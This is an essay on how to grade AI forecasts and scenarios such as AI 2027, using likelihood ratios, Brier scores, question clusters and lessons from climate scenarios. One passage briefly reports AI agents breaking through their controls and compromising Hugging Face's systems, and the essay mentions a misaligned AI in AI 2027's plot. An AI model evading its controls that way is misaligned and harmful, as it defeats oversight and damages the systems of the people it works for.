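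Lunt gave no probabilities either, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose AI 2027 implies a 70% chance that a theft comes to light during 2027, and Lunt's list implies 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours AI 2027 by

0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 to 1

If no theft happens, the evidence favours Lunt by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. This is a likelihood ratio, which readers can use to work out how far to shift their trust. After a theft, someone who had thought Lunt twice as likely to be right as AI 2027 would favour AI 2027 by 3.5 to 2.

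If no such theft had come to light in the previous four years, a common rule of thumb would give a baseline chance of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17%, for the next year, close to Lunt's 20%. If 2027 then passed without a theft, Lunt's Brier score of 0.04 would be far better than AI 2027's 0.49 but slightly worse than the baseline's 0.03, so beating AI 2027 would not show that Lunt had any special insight into espionage.

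The comparison also depends on the 70%. If the AI 2027 team would really have said 25%, a theft would favour them by only 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The lower figure may be closer to what they believed. In reply to Lunt, members of the team said they too expected timelines longer than 2027, and one agreed with most of the list as a description of the median case. They asked Lunt for the date by which superhuman programmers had an even chance of arriving. The team and Lunt therefore disagree much less than the story and the list do.

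Most of Lunt's predictions rest on the idea that language models are bad at "deep thinking", the unconscious search for new connections that produces clever jokes and scientific breakthroughs. If that is right, many of the predictions will come true together. They are far from independent, so a grader can't multiply the ratios for every item on the list. Five events at 3.5 to 1 would give about 525 to 1 only if they were independent.

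Lunt's prediction that AI still wouldn't generate important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident, already looks wrong. The Navier–Stokes solution is hard to attribute to shallow thinking or luck. This should make readers doubt Lunt's other predictions about what AI can do, though it has less bearing on whether Chinese spies will succeed.

A company deciding whether to protect its weights may not need to settle the disagreement between Lunt and AI 2027. Suppose a theft would cost it $10 billion and a $300 million security upgrade would certainly prevent one. The upgrade is worth buying if the chance of a theft is above 3%, and Lunt's 20% and AI 2027's 70% are both well above that. If the upgrade also slows research, bringing its total cost to $4 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. A company that trusted Lunt would then refuse the upgrade and one that trusted AI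 2027 would buy it, so it would be worth finding out which has the better record.

### What would a planner ask of the whole story?

Planners also judge scenarios as a whole. AI 2027 would get mixed marks on the criteria in this table, which come from Spaniol and Rowland's definition, the Government Office for Science's method and Wack's idea of a decision scenario.

| Criterion | How AI 2027 does |
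|---|---|
| Plausibility | Disputed. Lunt calls a date around 2027 absurd, while MIRI's reviewer found the race ending realistic and the slowdown too hopeful |
| Consistency | Mostly good, but one footnote gives a skilled person's OSWorld score as 70% and another equates such a person with 80% |
| Relevance | High for AI companies and security officials, lower for a school setting next year's budget |
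| Challenge to assumptions | Strong for readers who expected slow progress, weak for those who already feared a race |
| Range of the set | Narrow |
| Effect on decisions | Clear effects on debate, little evidence about decisions |

Plausibility is an awkward test because graders tend to find plausible what they already believe. Lunt and MIRI's reviewer read the same text and disagreed mainly about how likely its events were. A planner who asks whether a story is plausible is therefore asking for a rough probability, even if nobody writes it down.

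The most serious objection to AI 2027 under this standard is that one story with two endings isn't a set of scenarios. Both endings follow the same events up to October 2027, including the theft of the model and the arrival of superhuman programmers. An official who tested a policy on both would learn how it might work if AI companies slowed down on purpose, but not if the technology stalled by itself. The Government Office for Science covered that possibility in its "Slow Burn" scenario.

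The AI Futures Project has a partial answer, since it encouraged other people to write the rest of the set. It offered a prize for good alternative scenarios and named three existing stories that would have qualified. David Abecassis, who commented on early drafts, wrote another branch. A set by several writers may also be more varied than one from a single workshop, if Tschoegl and Armstrong are right about consulting forecasters who disagree. But somebody has to put that set together, and most people who read AI 2027 probably read no other scenarios like it.

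Lunt's list could be the basis for the missing story. In it, people broadly accept that language models have reached a plateau and are debating what should replace them. AI companions have become much more popular, especially with lonely young people, and low-quality AI writing is a growing nuisance. An official could test a policy on both this story and AI 2027 without deciding which is more likely. The Navier–Stokes result makes the plateau harder to believe, but a planner could instead attribute the stall to a lack of money or electricity.

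### What has AI 2027 changed?

AI 2027 has received attention, including from Vice President Vance. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, recommended it because such writing can help people notice important questions, which is a reason a scenario planner would give. Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus both reviewed the text before publication.

The AI Futures Project has reached some influential people more directly through its tabletop exercise. Participants have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The group says that many of them found it helpful for thinking about how AI might develop. That is encouraging, but people who give up four hours for an exercise may be inclined to say it helped. It would be stronger evidence if a company had tightened its security because of the exercise.

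The exercise also can't be credited entirely to the story, because each influenced the other. The team had run about 25 sessions by the time it published AI 2027, and drew on them in writing it.

Every session of the game starts after the theft, so players can practise responding to a theft but not preventing one. Wack would probably have asked whether the theft was predetermined. By his definition it isn't, because it doesn't follow from anything that has already happened. But the group's argument resembles his reasoning about oil, since it starts from what China wants and what the companies can realistically stop.

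AI 2027 also set off a public argument, which was one of its aims. Lunt's article opens with a remark by Alexander that the team wanted to be concrete enough for people to call the story totally wrong and "write their own thing", which Lunt then did. Under the planning standard, the article therefore counts as a small success for AI 2027, even if all of Lunt's predictions come true.

Influence can also do harm. Lunt thinks AI will eventually be a major danger, but worries that if nothing like the story has happened by 2028, people might dismiss warnings about AI the way they dismissed the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. A planner should count that as a harm, and it would be much greater if AI 2027 turned out to be badly wrong than if it were a year or two early.

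### Can a label control how people read a story?

The team tried to prevent misreadings with disclaimers on the opening page. Lunt accepts that the team admitted high uncertainty, but argues that the presentation conveyed the opposite. Lunt imagines someone who is "highly uncertain" about when they will die, but names a Thursday in January 2073 at three seconds past 4:18 pm and backs it up with a graph. Most people would think that the person knew something.

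Lunt found the same problem in the 193 pages of supplements. For example, the team estimated how long AI would take to get from superhuman programmer to superhuman researcher by listing four possibilities and giving them probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt traced these percentages to the authors' intuitions and suspected that they were so close to 25% because there were four options. Lunt didn't object to guessing, but wanted the front page to describe the forecast as a mathematical combination of guesses.

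This one critic's reaction doesn't show how most people read the text. But labels also failed with Shell's middle scenarios and with the readers who took AI 2027 as a recommendation. Researchers could test whether labels work by giving two groups the same story, labeled "best guess" for one and "not a prediction" for the other, and asking both how likely the main events are. If both groups gave the same answers, the label would mainly be protecting the author.

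### How can each standard go wrong?

A planner can find a reason to praise AI 2027 whatever happens. If China steals a model, the story was a timely warning. If it doesn't, perhaps the warning persuaded companies to improve their security. If the companies do nothing and no model is stolen, the story still got people thinking. Any of these could be true, but if a standard allows all of them, a grader can't use it to tell a good scenario from a bad one. Wack's version is stricter because under it, a scenario that everyone ignores has failed. But a grader who uses it has to work out what people would have done without the scenario, and historians still disagree about this in Shell's case fifty years later.

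Scoring can be unfair to detailed writing. Suppose AI 2027's authors thought there was a 60% chance that some government would steal a leading model in 2027, but only a 5% chance that it would happen in February, in 25 pieces, by the route they describe. If China steals a model in May by bribing an engineer, a grader who marks every sentence right or wrong will record several errors. The Brier score itself would barely penalize an author who had stated the 5% if the exact version didn't happen. The unfairness comes from treating every detail as a confident prediction, and a writer who expects this will leave details out, including ones that a head of security could have used.

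Scoring can also reward people for choosing easy questions. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score of 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, but less than 0.05 on one with a 95% chance. Lunt's list includes some fairly safe predictions, such as that nobody will know how to align AI safely by the end of 2027. Someone who filled a list with items like that could easily get a better average than AI 2027, which predicts when AI will overtake the best programmers. The scores would be comparable only if both sides had answered the same questions.

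## Can scenarios and scored forecasts be combined?

Some planners put probabilities on scenarios as early as the 1970s. Millett describes a team at General Electric that wrote four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and gave each an intuitive probability. But a probability for a whole scenario is hard to score, because people can disagree about whether such a broad future happened. A more recent proposal puts probabilities on smaller events.

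### Question clusters

Peter Scoblic, a scenario planner, and Philip Tetlock argue in their 2020 proposal, *A Better Crystal Ball*, that scenarios and forecasts have opposite faults. RAND had just published four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". A policymaker who learns that China may rise, collapse or do something in between still doesn't know what to prepare for. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but the policymaker wants to know how much of a threat China will be over the coming decades.

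Their method has five steps:

1. Pick two important uncertainties, such as the strength of China's political leadership and the strength of its economy, and combine their extremes into contrasting scenarios.
2. For each scenario, write a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would suggest that it is unfolding.
3. Ask good forecasters for probabilities, and have them update as news comes in.
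4. Watch the whole cluster, and reconsider policy if the forecasts are all moving towards the same scenario.
5. As events settle the questions, revise the scenarios and write new questions.

Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who can see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. For "Triumphant China", Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers.

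Intelligence agencies already keep lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Unlike these signs, a forecast can change before anything happens. If good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of China taking Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could use that immediately, although it could learn little about 2050 from that change alone.

Writing the questions beforehand also protects planners from confirmation bias. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic warns that people who insist a scenario isn't a prediction may still adopt it as their main hypothesis and start seeing evidence for it everywhere.

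The China questions also show how weak a signal can be. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so the answer to the growth question was No. Suppose growth above 10% had a 5% chance under "Triumphant China" and a 1% chance under the other three scenarios. Someone who gave "Triumphant China" a 25% chance should then have lowered it to

(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.99) ≈ 24%

A Yes would have raised it to about 63%. But a Yes was very unlikely, so the question was never likely to change anyone's views much.

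### A trial with three futures for 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, tried a simplified version of Tetlock's idea. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) combined two uncertainties, US–China tensions and the fortunes of the American AI industry, into three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry booms. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms, helped by remote work. *Future Indices* left out the fourth combination because the experts consulted thought it unlikely.

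They then listed predictors for each scenario and found statistics to represent them. Visas, trade, opinion polls and Chinese military flights stood in for "tensions", for example. A crowd drawn from about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted the statistics. For each one, Page and colleagues calculated a "trend departure":

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

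The crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. That gap was about 0.9 times the width of the interval, which was $156 billion.

| Predictor | Expected departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More Pentagon spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
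| More commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| More migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | Not used |
| More remote technology work | 5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and that company spending slightly favoured "Tense Economic-Security Balance". This looks good in hindsight, since by 2025 the AI industry was booming and the United States and China were fighting over tariffs and computer chips.

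But the conclusion depended on human judgement. If Page and colleagues had simply averaged the departures for and against each scenario, "Virtually Integrated" would have come first with 0.86, "Tense Economic-Security Balance" second with 0.33, and "Domestic & Securitized" last with −0.86. The huge figure for remote work, which probably reflected the pandemic, would have outweighed everything else. They did not average across predictors, and warned that doing so with so few predictors would magnify errors.

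After 16 of the questions had resolved, CSET reported that the crowd might be good at spotting when a statistic would depart from its past trend. That is a small sample, and it tests only the forecasts of the statistics, not the inference from those statistics to a scenario.

### The debate in *Foresight*

In 2021 *Foresight*, a journal for practising forecasters, reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article with six commentaries. According to the editor's summary in Tashman (2021), *Preview of Foresight #63 (2021-Q4)*, most of the featured commentators replied that scenarios are about plausibility, and that people can't really think in probabilities about deep uncertainty. This was the old dispute over long-range probabilities, but some commentators had a more practical doubt. Robert Fildes, one of them, recalls in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* that they accepted superforecasters'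 skill as real but thought it too small to make much difference to scenarios.

In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic asked readers to weigh two possible mistakes: believing that something is forecastable when it isn't, and believing that it isn't when it is. They suggested asking, in each setting, which mistake is more likely and which would do more harm. For example, a company that trusts a worthless forecast of oil prices may build a refinery it doesn't need, while a government that dismisses a good forecast of a pandemic may fail to order masks.

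This is a sensible way to choose between methods, but it doesn't fully answer the planners. To know which mistake is more likely, people need a record of forecasts on similar subjects, which may not exist for an unprecedented event. A question cluster also measures skill only on short-range questions. The forecasters may estimate next year's economic growth very well while everyone remains wrong about what that growth means for 2050.

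Fildes thought it more plausible to use forecasters to check whether scenarios still fit the facts as they develop, and to discard those that don't. He also thought planners were wrong to keep forecasting out of scenarios, since any good scenario contains trends and events with their own probabilities. Without them, he wrote, a scenario might be no more than a "convincing fairy tale".

Tashman also describes a compromise by Steve Morlidge and Paul Goodwin, who use possibility theory to rate how plausible each future is. These ratings don't have to add up to 100%, so a planner can call two rival scenarios fully possible and add a third without lowering either rating. But a grader learns almost nothing when a "fully possible" scenario fails to happen.

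Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* and found strong evidence that trained forecasters and statistical models improve predictions. He found little evidence that scenario methods work, partly because the field has shown little interest in testing them. fp21 treated this as a reason to use scenarios with caution, not to abandon them.

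It is also unclear whether better scenarios lead to better forecasts. Fildes cites a study of the Syrian refugee crisis in which people wrote scenarios and made forecasts from them. The quality of the scenarios was unrelated to the accuracy of the forecasts. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, found little evidence that scenarios reduce forecasters' biases. They suggest this may be because researchers gave people very short scenarios written by others. But they think scenarios can explain the reasoning behind a forecast, and that a numerical model can expose contradictions in a story.

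### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers faced the same choice after the IPCC published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse-gas emissions in 2000 and gave none of them a probability. In May 2001, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it (Schneider, 2001). Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the IPCC's work on the scenarios, and his colleague Arnulf Grübler disagreed two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely.

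Each side had a good reason. An engineer who builds a sea wall has to choose its height. If scientists won't say which emissions are likely, the engineer has to guess, probably knowing less than they do. But future emissions depend partly on what governments decide after seeing the scenarios. A researcher who gives high emissions a low probability may be assuming that governments will act, and that low probability may make governments feel less need to act.

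One way to combine scenarios and forecasts is to estimate what would follow from each scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) did this by estimating the probability of dangerous warming under different emissions paths. Governments could then compare the risks of those paths, but still had no estimate of which path the world would take.

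People have treated scenarios as likely even when their creators gave no probabilities. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* describes how this happened to a later pathway with very high emissions. Its creators placed it at the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available without climate policy, and said they attached "no likelihood or preference" to it. Other researchers and journalists still came to call it "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen if nobody does anything. Carbon Brief blames poor communication between energy modellers and climate modellers.

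Even the 90th percentile means only that about nine-tenths of the published scenarios had lower emissions. It is easy to misread as a 10% chance of emissions at least that high. If researchers had written more high-emissions scenarios, the percentile would have changed even if high emissions were no more likely.

The pathway still has defenders. *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports a paper in which Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy argued that this pathway was the most appropriate for studying the effects of climate change up to 2050. They could be right about 2050 even if the pathway is much too high for 2100. A good match in the early years doesn't show that a path will continue, which is also true of AI 2027's pace multiplier.

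### Scoring the model and its assumptions separately

Climate researchers have also found a fair way to grade old projections. A climate model calculates how much the planet will warm for a given path of emissions. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that a model with perfect physics would still predict the wrong temperature if its makers had assumed the wrong emissions. Some modelers expected 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2020, but the actual figure was about 414.

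Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, therefore tested models published between 1970 and 2007 in two ways. They compared the predicted warming with what happened, and then compared how much warming each model produced for a given "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. For the second test they calculated

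implied response = F × ΔT / ΔE

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔE is the change in forcing, and F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre.

Suppose an old climate model assumed that forcing would rise by 2 watts per square metre and predicted 1°C of warming. Forcing actually rose by 1.5 watts, and the planet warmed by 0.75°C. The prediction was a third too high, but the predicted and observed warming both work out to 0.5°C per watt, or 1.85°C for the 3.7 watts that a doubling of CO2 would add. The modellers were right about how the climate responds to forcing but overestimated how much people would emit.

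Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of 17 projections agreed with the observations on this test. This is stronger evidence for the models than a few temperature predictions that were right by luck, because the test checks the relationship the predictions depend on.

A grader could treat AI 2027 similarly. In the story, superintelligence arrives about nine months after an AI can do the work of the best human programmer. If such an AI arrives in 2029 and superintelligence follows nine months later, the story will have been wrong about the date but right about the gap.

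This resembles the excuse that "only the timing was off", except that Hausfather and colleagues could put the real forcing into a formula that didn't depend on anyone's memory of what the modellers had meant. A grader of AI 2027 would need a similar rule, written before the AI programmer arrives, for how the gap should change if computing power grows more slowly than in the story. The AI Futures Project's forecasting models could provide that rule, but there is no equation for the plot about spies and committees.

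*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that is better suited to conditional scoring. It takes a path of AI capabilities as given and calculates the effects on growth, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In 2030 a grader could enter the actual share of work that AI has taken over and check whether the predicted unemployment was right, even if none of the scenarios had come true.

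Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults and found that the median answers fitted their middle scenario, "substantial" change. This doesn't show that the middle scenario is probable, or even that many respondents expected it. If 40% of people expected modest change, 20% substantial and 40% extreme, the median would still be substantial.

### AI scenarios for planning and for forecasting

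Some recent AI scenarios follow the planning tradition. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published at the Wharton business school on 24 November, sets out different paths for business leaders to consider as they plan. It begins with signals from the previous six months that point in different directions, such as AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

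These signals are close to a question cluster, but Snyder chose them after they had happened, so nobody can earn a score for predicting them. A forecaster could turn the Hugging Face incident into a question about whether agents will cause another serious breach by the end of 2027. The answer would help business leaders choose between the four scenarios only if a breach were more likely under some of them than under others.

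The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, describes scenarios of AI progress and asks a panel of experts to assign a probability to each. One way to score these probabilities is to ask which scenario a named panel of judges will consider closest to reality on a fixed date. The judges then have to choose one even if reality contains something from each.

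The institute also asks about specific milestones. Its May 2026 survey, reported by Lee (2026) in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가*, asked when AI will manage 80% of software tasks that take eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Superforecasters don't usually expect faster progress than experts, and Todd found that they had underestimated AI by more. But even their median is later than March 2027, when AI in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story matches the best human programmer, which is probably harder than the survey's milestone.

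### A worked example for AI 2027

To use Scoblic and Tetlock's method on AI 2027, a grader would need rival scenarios. Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, reminds readers that scenarios normally overlap and don't cover every possibility. Probabilities can't be divided among them until someone defines them more strictly. The following definitions do so by comparing the speed of AI progress in 2028 with its speed in 2026:

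- **Race:** progress is more than twice as fast, as AI takes over AI research.
- **Steady:** progress is between half and twice as fast.
- **Plateau:** progress is less than half as fast.

The grader also needs questions that will resolve sooner. One could be whether METR will report, by 30 September 2027, an AI that completes 24-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. If the task length at that success rate is about 6 hours at the end of 2026, as Todd expected, it would have to double twice in nine months. Another could be whether a randomised trial will find, by the end of 2027, that AI makes experienced programmers at least twice as fast. All the probabilities below are invented.

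| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of a 24-hour AI | Chance of programmers working twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Steady | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Plateau | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Before either question resolves, the overall chance of a 24-hour AI is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 51%

If METR reports one in time, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of Race:

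(0.2 × 0.9) / 0.51 ≈ 35%

| Scenario | Before | If METR reports a 24-hour AI | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 35% | 4% |
| Steady | 50% | 59% | 41% |
| Plateau | 30% | 6% | 55% |

A Yes answer would nearly rule out Plateau, but Steady would still be more likely than Race. The result would mainly show that progress hadn't stalled, and wouldn't prove that AI 2027 was right.

The result should also raise the chance of a positive result in the programmers' trial from 20% to about 30%, assuming the questions are independent within each scenario. If the trial then finds that programmers work twice as fast, the probability of Race rises to 70%; otherwise it falls back to 20%. So a grader who wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development should give more weight to the trial than to the test of coding tasks.

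People don't have to wait for METR either. If forecasters become more optimistic and raise the chance of a 24-hour AI from 51% to 70%, and their reasons affect the scenarios only through that question, the probability of Race should already rise to

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 26%

The method also gives each side its own score, in addition to comparing it with one rival. If the answer is Yes, someone who believed in Race and said 90% would have a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who believed in Plateau and said 10% would score 0.81.

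### Where the method is weak

The numbers in the middle of the calculation are the easiest to dispute. If defenders of Steady said afterwards that they had always given a 24-hour AI an 85% chance, the same Yes would raise Race from 20% to 28% instead of 35%. Rival camps therefore have to agree on these probabilities beforehand. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate bets of this kind, staking their reputations on the answers, and that scorecards record whether they honour the bets.

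Agreement doesn't ensure that anyone has chosen the right signals. People are poor at recognising important events as they happen. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which showed that diplomats often misjudged which events would matter to historians. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of the gene-editing method CRISPR. No journalist wrote about the 2012 paper that described it, but its co-discoverers won the Nobel prize in chemistry eight years later. A question cluster written in 2012 would probably have left CRISPR out.

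The question writers may also fail to imagine some futures. Suppose AI progress speeds up in 2027, but companies stop releasing their best models and METR can't test them. The question about a 24-hour AI resolves No, and the probability of Plateau rises to 55% even though progress is speeding up. Setting aside 10% for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how likely a 24-hour AI would be in a future they haven't thought of.

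Defining the scenarios strictly also has a drawback. The Race category includes AI 2027, but also any other future in which AI progress more than doubles in speed, with or without Chinese spies, a misaligned AI or a human catastrophe, so evidence for Race is only indirect evidence for the rest of AI 2027's plot.

Some of the most important differences between scenarios can't produce early signals. AI 2027's two endings diverge only in October 2027, so any question about earlier events in the story has the same answer in both. Forecasters could predict those answers well and still not learn which ending is more likely.
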